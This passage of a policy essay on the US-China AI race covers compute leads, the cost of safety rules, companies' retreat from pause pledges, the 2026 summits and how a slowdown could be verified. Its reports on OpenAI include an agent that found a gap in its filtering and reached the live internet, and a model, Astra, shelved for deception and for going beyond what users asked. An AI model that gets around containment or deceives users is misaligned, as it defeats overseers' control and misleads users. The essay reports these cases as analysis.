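Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and America couldn't, if export controls failed while America was slowing down, and if America lost its lead by accident. The table applies his numbers and the square-root rule to the first two cases. The calculations assume that three equal Chinese companies would pool their compute, and that failed controls would eventually cut the national ratio from nine to two, with each company's share unchanged.

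| Situation | American laboratory's compute relative to its rival | Research speed relative to its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| China pools its compute | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Export controls fail | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Chinese pooling alone would leave the United States almost no room to slow down for caution, and if export controls also failed, the American laboratory would be slower than its Chinese rival even at full speed. American companies could respond by pooling too, though they compete with one another and might need the government's help. On Parrack's numbers, whether the United States can pace itself and stay ahead seems to depend mainly on keeping the chips out of China.

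An accidental loss of the lead might be reversible. An American laboratory that fell three months behind and then returned to full speed, at 1.9 times its rival's pace, would catch up in a little over three months. But that speed advantage applies only if both sides have equally capable AI. A Chinese laboratory that was ahead would have better AI to help with its research. If that alone made it 1.9 times as fast, the American advantage would be gone and the United States could be unable to recover the lead, which is the outcome that worries Chris Brose. Because the measurements are so uncertain, a cautious government would start slowing down well before its estimated lead reached zero.

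### What safety rules cost

Most safety rules that American legislators have debated are far milder than pacing. Bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities, report serious problems and protect whistleblowers. Two nonprofits that run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. Based on these figures, Alexander assumes that testing would cost a big company $25 million. Training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about a thousandth to the cost.

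People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He adds another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. With both costs included, an American model that could have been ten times bigger than China's best would be about 9.8 times bigger.

Krishnan replies that such costs also affect the rest of the business. He says Facebook's legal department is about 2.5% of its staff but slows the business by much more than that, and AI companies depend on trying things quickly. He also worries that rules tend to accumulate, and that the young researchers companies want most will dislike compliance work. A commenter disagreed about the researchers. He said the strong ones he knows mostly want to build AGI with care, and many have gone to Anthropic.

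Alexander's tenfold increase already covers some of the friction Krishnan describes, but it comes from a few informal conversations. Krishnan has no measurement either, only the comparison with Facebook. If a company's compute doubles every nine months, as new capacity does worldwide, it makes up a 2% loss in about eight days and a 10% loss in less than six weeks. Alexander's estimate therefore implies a trivial delay compared with a three-month lead, and the friction Krishnan describes would have to be much greater than Alexander estimates before the rules could end that lead.

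Alexander also thinks the rules could help America stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased weights, and safety advocates want chips that reveal their location, which would make smuggling harder. Krishnan accepts that better security could help, but only to the extent that China advances by stealing. He agrees with Alexander that export controls are probably worth having, and mainly advises judging each rule separately. A reporting rule takes up some staff time. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would set American companies back much more if Chinese developers kept going at full speed, because it is nearly as long as the lead that Raschka measured.

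## Whether companies have used a lead for safety

American companies have led Chinese ones for as long as they have warned about losing control of AI. If a lead makes developers more careful, their promises and conduct should show it by now.

### What the companies promised

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. Some of these let a company do less if its competitors lack similar safeguards. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote that year that its adoption of its own protocols might depend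 on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Neither company named China, so these conditions apply to American competitors such as Meta as much as to Chinese ones such as DeepSeek.

Anthropic's original promise was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly.

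On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

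Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate was "anti-regulatory". And no company could build some of the safeguards it would eventually need alone, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement that cites "heightened competition".

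These explanations refer to "developers" and "competitors" without naming China or any American company. According to Amodei, the other American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months from Anthropic, while Chinese ones are 6 to 12 months behind, so the competitors most likely to overtake Anthropic if it paused were American.

In explaining why it weakened its safety pledge, Anthropic complained that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Officials had spent the previous year justifying that shift by the need to beat China, so the argument that America must win probably contributed indirectly to Anthropic's decision.

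Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no company's safety commitments were worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, it had always said it would revise the policy, and it announced this revision openly. But it also said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher danger levels. It gave up the promise before keeping it became difficult, so nobody found out whether it would have kept it then.

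### A promise to spend a lead

The February policy also contains the closest thing to a written commitment to use a lead for safety. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research, and what Anthropic promises depends on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
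- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

This leaves out the situation in which a close competitor is careless or Anthropic can't tell how careful that competitor is, which is when people most fear a race. In April Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That wording, which remains in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, leaves the decision entirely to the company.

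A lead over China alone would not trigger Anthropic's promise to delay, because the clause refers to any competitor. If OpenAI were six weeks behind, Anthropic would not have to delay, even if it were a year ahead of every Chinese developer.

### When companies did hold back

OpenAI had made no promise of this kind, but it slowed down more visibly than anyone else in 2026. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, as did many experiments that did not yet meet its new security rules.

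OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from each other, and to build monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity while it runs. If the monitoring flags a likely breach and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the model. The company estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the systems it monitors. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

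The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Less than a month later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

The new controls failed quickly. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested for others by attacking the system. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Campbell's *OpenAI says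 it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that the company no longer lets frontier models use the live internet during training.

During that pause OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond what users asked without checking back. OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers in mid-November.

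A lead over China probably had little to do with any of this. OpenAI did not mention China when it announced the August pause, and each time it was reacting to a fault in its own systems. It also did not have much of a lead over its American rivals. In November, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

The two pauses total 25 days, more than a quarter of the three-month lead that Raschka measured in December over the best Chinese open-weight model. The United States did not lose 25 days, because Anthropic and Google kept working. A company that isn't in front can pause without shortening the national lead at all. It does lose ground to other American companies, and OpenAI was willing to lose at least a little.

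OpenAI's caution is weak evidence against the simplest race models, in which a developer with a close rival cuts corners. OpenAI probably had reasons for caution that those models leave out, such as the risk that a second attack like the one on Hugging Face would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview fits the argument for a lead much better. Anthropic restricted the model because it was far better at hacking than earlier models. The restriction on models of that class began in April and lasted about two months, until the company put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

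Anthropic needed a lead over China for withholding Mythos to work. If a Chinese company had already released an equally capable open-weight model, attackers could have used that, and withholding Mythos would have protected hardly anyone. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which has some of the same hacking ability, followed less than five months later, after Anthropic's two-month delay had ended. Anthropic needed a lead over OpenAI and Google just as much, for the same reason.

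However, the danger in this case was misuse. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but kept developing stronger ones, which gave more time to defenders but not to alignment researchers. None of the 2026 cases shows a company delaying its research because its lead over China was large enough to allow it.

### Meanwhile, progress got faster

From August to October, while OpenAI was stopping and starting, METR examined how fast Anthropic was progressing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which METR's researchers reviewed internal performance data, staffing, compute and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period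 as March 2024 to October 2025.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR also notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

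Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI might have to speed up researchers about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress. This is because progress also depends on compute to test ideas and train the final model, and new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

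If the pace of progress really has doubled, Anthropic would have to stop work for six months of every year to return to its old average pace. At the lower estimate of 1.4 times, it would have to stop for about three and a half months. Two weeks or 11 days is very little pacing by comparison.

The case for a lead was that the leader would use it to go more slowly than it could, but Anthropic's models were improving faster than ever. Faster research is not necessarily less safe, though. The same AI labour can work on alignment, and some of that work might speed up more because it needs less compute than training bigger models. METR's estimate measures what the models can do, not how well anyone understands them.

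Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for this. In the February version, the threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In early November the company told prospective investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

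Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. The February policy lists what the company will do instead, including keeping records of all critical development work, using AI to search them for signs of trouble, testing its models' alignment systematically and getting an outside expert to review its risk report. These are useful precautions, but Anthropic also says in the policy that it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

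The threshold also matters for Anthropic's promise to use a lead for safety, because Anthropic meant the threshold to match its definition of a "highly capable" model. By its own account, then, Anthropic has such a model or expects one soon. It would be required to delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. It almost certainly lacks that evidence, more because OpenAI is so close behind than because of Chinese competition.

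### The people who build it ask for help

Many employees of the leading AI companies want it to be possible to slow down. On 28 July they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories were worried about competitive pressure as AI was starting to automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

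The signatories asked for the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The endorsement required little of them, but it was still unusual for companies to ask for a way to slow their own industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI briefly slowed down on its own the following month.

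Others thought the companies were asking for help with a problem they could stop causing. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped commitment to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

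Anthropic answers the charge about pausing by citing the collective action problem and Amodei's belief that its example has made competitors safer. OpenAI and Google also have competitor clauses, so Anthropic was not unusual in making its caution depend on others, and it held out longer than they did. But the facts in the complaint are accurate. Anthropic said that uncontrolled self-improvement could outrun human understanding, and two months later it told investors it was crossing its own threshold for that kind of progress.

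### What only the government can do

If no company will slow down much alone, they have to slow down together, which is risky because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, they would be limiting what they sell, much as a cartel does, and good motives might not protect them. Shared safety tests are easier to defend than an agreement to delay models. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but customers and competitors could still sue.

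A law that set the same limits for everyone would solve both problems. The companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another, and none would fall behind the others by complying. OpenAI asked for something in this direction on 9 September, three days before Amodei called for a slowdown. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said it wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and would support state laws until then.

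The Trump administration has refused to slow the industry down, citing China. The White House accord of September sets no limit on speed, and Mike Johnson and David Sacks would leave any slowdown to the companies, which say they can't manage one without the government. The race with China therefore blocks a slowdown with government involvement, the one kind that American companies say they could all accept, even though the race was meant to give them time to slow down.

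### After the September calls

The clearest result of Amodei's appeal is that outside evaluators have gained access to AI companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI made similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

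These arrangements have no end date and take up little research time, so neither company needed a lead over China to adopt them. OpenAI followed Anthropic within about a month, which gives some support to Amodei's belief that good practice spreads by example. The evaluators can say publicly that a company is going too fast, but they cannot make it stop.

There has been less actual slowing. Anthropic adopted its 14-day trial waiting period in November. According to the title of StanislavKrym's post on Amodei's essay of that month, there was also a six-week pause in pretraining, the first stage of training. If Anthropic took that pause while it was ahead of everyone else, it came closer than any other company to doing what Amodei recommends, although six weeks is far less than the extra year or two he hopes for.

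As of early December, no American law or agreement limited how fast a company could develop AI. Two months after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, their companies were both selling new flagship models.

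## Whether an American lead makes agreement with China easier

American officials say they can't slow AI companies down because China wouldn't slow down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. A working agreement with Beijing would remove that objection. It would also complete the third step of Amodei's plan, coordination with authoritarian governments. Supporters of an American lead think it is the best way to get such an agreement, while critics think pursuing a lead drives China away.

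### Two opposed predictions

On one view, China will bargain seriously only while it is behind. A country that expects to lose might accept limits on both sides to stop the gap from growing, but it would have little reason to accept them if it expected to win. Bessent gave this explanation in May, during the first Trump–Xi summit of the year, when he said the two countries could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026) reported that he doubted the talks would be the same if China were that far ahead.

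The opposite prediction is that a drive for dominance destroys the trust an agreement needs. If Chinese leaders believe that America means to stay ahead for good, they may see any offer of mutual restraint as a trick to keep them in second place. They might then develop AI faster, or try to sabotage the American project.

If being behind makes China more willing to accept limits, as Bessent reasons, then being ahead should make the United States less willing, and an agreement requires both countries to accept them.

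Suppose the winner of a race gets 10 and the loser gets nothing, while the risk of disaster makes racing worth 2 less to each country. An agreement removes the risk and leaves 8 for the two countries to divide. If they are equally likely to win, racing is worth 3 to each, so both would accept an even split of 4. If America has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 6 to America and nothing to China. China would still accept 4, but America would refuse it and might hold out for 7.

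Racing is worth 6 in total in both cases, so there is always some division of the 8 that both sides should prefer to racing. In this example, the lead affects each side's terms but not whether a deal is possible. The political scientist James Fearon made a similar point about war in 1995. He argued that countries fight anyway because of secrets, promises that nobody can enforce and prizes that are hard to divide. AI has all of these problems, since companies hide their best models and two countries cannot share "global dominance".

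Amodei wants any near-term slowdown to preserve the American lead, which amounts to asking for the unequal deal. China rejects such terms, at least in public. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" and that neither country should stand above the other, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

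### How a rival might stop the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes what a country might do instead of bargaining. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, is a more obvious critic of a race for dominance than Schmidt and Wang, who are both prominent advocates of beating China.

They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. In either case, wrecking the project early would look safer than waiting. The possible attacks become steadily more drastic:

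1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil its training runs.
3. Hackers openly attack its data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces destroy the data centres.

If each superpower can sabotage the other's AI projects, neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations between AI superpowers. To make this deterrence more stable, they suggest that governments warn each other which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. They also want the United States to make more of its own chips, but they think an attempt to turn American strength into a monopoly would invite attack.

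A dangerous AI project is much harder to recognise than a missile launch. A data centre that is training a dangerous system can look like one that is answering customers' questions, and outsiders cannot see a better algorithm. AI also improves gradually, so it is unclear when a rival should act. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and there has been no public report of Chinese sabotage in response, though outsiders might not notice secret sabotage.

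An attack on a data centre might gain the attacker only a few months, because the company that lost it could restore its model from a backup and continue elsewhere. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres would also risk a catastrophic war. A government that feared sabotage might hide and scatter its computers, which would make them harder to inspect.

These objections are strong enough that nobody should rely on sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance. But states already spy on and hack one another, so the milder attacks are plausible. They also become more tempting as a rival's lead starts to look decisive. Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months would therefore give Beijing more reason both to bargain and to attack.

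### Three summits

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the two delegations discussed a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that they had talked about "standard guardrails", but the governments announced no formal framework or working group (Briefs, *Trump Says He And Xi Talked AI Guardrails. Nothing Got Signed*, 2026). China's public comments were vaguer than Bessent's (Geopolitechs, *What Did the Trump–Xi Summit Actually Achieve?*).

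In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains why Beijing was interested. Chinese officials at first suspected that Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview were hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. Then they worried that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. This gives Bessent some support, since China was exposed partly because it was behind. But Lee thinks this worry gave China a reason to discuss misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication, which is much less than accepting a slower pace.

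Xi made his return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi said the same day that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI development under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

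The visit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the dialogue seventh and calls it the "AI Dialogue".

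*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that neither government defined an incident and that it was unclear what each would have to tell the other. A channel for reporting incidents could be useful if a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese companies, since Beijing might otherwise mistake the attack for a government operation. But it would help only after something had gone wrong. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

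On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could help with loss of control, unlike the May proposal, which was about non-state actors. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

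Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed at least "minimum guardrails" would be good but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and wouldn't allow it.

The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He insisted that competition would not affect it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding would extend that principle to other major operations. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump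 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

| Outcome | Who announced it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Both governments | Any commitment to act on what they discuss |
| Incident channel | Both governments | A definition of an incident |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | Any content |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent | A way to check compliance |

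None of these is a treaty, and none limits how fast anyone can develop AI. The guardrails and the military understanding are especially uncertain because the evidence for them comes from television interviews with Trump and Bessent. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reports that Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention either agreement or a November session of the new dialogue.

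### How China sees the offer

Xi had made the same point about human control when he opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up. He did not offer to slow Chinese developers down in any of these remarks. The Center for American Progress suspects, as Amodei does, that the Communist Party fears for its own rule, and thinks the party probably worries more about a reckless American company than about Chinese ones.

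China's commerce ministry nevertheless rejected Amodei's September essay, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while proposing to cut off its chip supply and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

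The state-run Global Times then argued that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), one of its experts, Ma Jihua, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, though short, are evidence against his claim. But the complaint about Amodei's plan is partly accurate, because the plan does depend on restricting China's supply of chips. Beijing would find it hard to tell a sincere safety proposal with that condition from an attempt to hold China back.

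China's state broadcaster, CCTV, was more constructive in a post before the September talks. It called for the two countries to separate genuine security threats from ordinary competition, and for Washington to show that any rules would also bind American companies, with third-party audits. It also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Center for American Progress thinks the demand about American companies has mostly been met, since Washington has delayed some American releases and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. However, the Trump administration keeps its framework for reviewing models secret, so Beijing can't easily check how strict it is.

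Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, joined Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The proposal addresses a risk very close to the one that worried Amodei in 2026. At a later meeting in Venice, the group called for international emergency planning and research into ways to verify AI safety claims. Yao and his colleagues don't speak for Xi, but American negotiators could start from proposals that prominent Chinese scientists have already signed.

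### How to check that the other side has slowed down

A slowdown agreement would have to rely on something inspectors can measure, and computing power is the easiest to measure. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run.

The chip count would start with sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips. Each country would then declare its stock, and inspectors would check serial numbers at its data centres. Smuggled chips would be missing from the official records, and outsiders would find it harder to track chips that Huawei makes inside China.

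A stricter limit on training makes secret data centres harder to find, because smaller ones can break it. The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. A thousand of them could exceed the limit in about a month, and they would use less than two megawatts, so they could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

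A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would be much easier to enforce. Even 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach it and would use about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. Newer chips would make cheating quicker under either limit. Still, inspectors have a much better chance of verifying a slowdown at the frontier than a halt that also covers small models.

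They would also have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips, repeat parts of the training and see whether the results matched. If 1% of the chips were being used to break the rules, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, however many chips there were.

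Training is harder to distinguish from serving customers now that companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, because a model in such training spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. Inspectors would also need to protect each country's secrets, since a rival could use knowledge of a data centre to steal a model or plan the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. And counting chips would not reveal a better algorithm. To enforce something like Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, inspectors would have to know which models a company's own researchers were using. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to find that out, but no Chinese company is known to have given outsiders similar access.

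*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 survey by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. Together these could eventually catch most large violations, but nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies. Governments could begin sooner with declarations, sales records and visits to the biggest sites, if they were willing to accept some uncertainty.

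The American lead in compute makes that uncertainty easier for Washington to accept. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China. If China hid a tenth of its chips, its secret compute would equal only about 1% of America's total. But if America hid a tenth of its chips, its secret compute would nearly equal China's total. America's lead therefore gives China reason to demand very strict inspections, even though it lets America tolerate imperfect ones.

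### What the 2026 summits suggest

Events in 2026 give some support to the idea that an American lead makes China willing to talk, but little to the idea that it produces an agreement to slow down. China did talk while it was behind, and Lee's account of Mythos explains how an American advance could have encouraged it to. The talks also continued under American pressure, with Xi meeting Trump three days after Washington tightened its chip limits on 16 November. This is evidence against the strongest version of the prediction that pressure destroys cooperation.

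However, in the public record, the obstacle was often the leading country's reluctance. The Straits Times reported that Trump said in September he hesitated to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The bargaining example predicts this reluctance in a country that expects to win. Bessent may still be right that China would refuse to pause, but nobody knows, because neither government has said publicly that it proposed a verified slowdown to the other.

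Three summits in one year are not enough to isolate the effect of the American lead. Both governments also had a trade truce to protect, which they had extended only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face had made the dangers of AI more vivid for everyone. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators reversed Bessent's explanation, saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. By the British institute's estimates, the American lead in cyber capability did not grow during the year, while the talks became more specific. That counts slightly against Bessent's explanation, but the shared dangers could be why the talks became more specific.

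Nuclear history is mixed too. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once an international system of control was in place. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries agreed to a partial test ban in 1963, when America had several times as many warheads, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before. They agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

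## Whether a democratic winner would be safe from its own misuse of AI

If there is no agreement with China, the United States may win the AI race. A democratic government can misuse AI against its own people, and so can a company based in a democracy. Most arguments for an American lead still treat an American victory as the safe outcome because a democracy would hold the power.

### From a democratic country to a company

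American voters choose their president and Congress, but not the executives who decide how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train the most powerful models and who gets to use them first. Shareholders and boards have some control over these executives, but it can be weak. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

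In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei lists those he fears might use AI to seize or keep power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centres and then AI companies. He admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the chief executive of an AI company to include such companies. But they control the data centres and models, and he thinks they could use their products to brainwash users. He adds that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or look very suspicious.

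Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate for AI companies. He suggests, among other remedies, that they publicly promise not to do certain things, such as stockpile military hardware. But a company can easily withdraw such a promise, as Google did. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It dropped those pledges from the new principles it introduced in February 2025, in the same post in which Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI.

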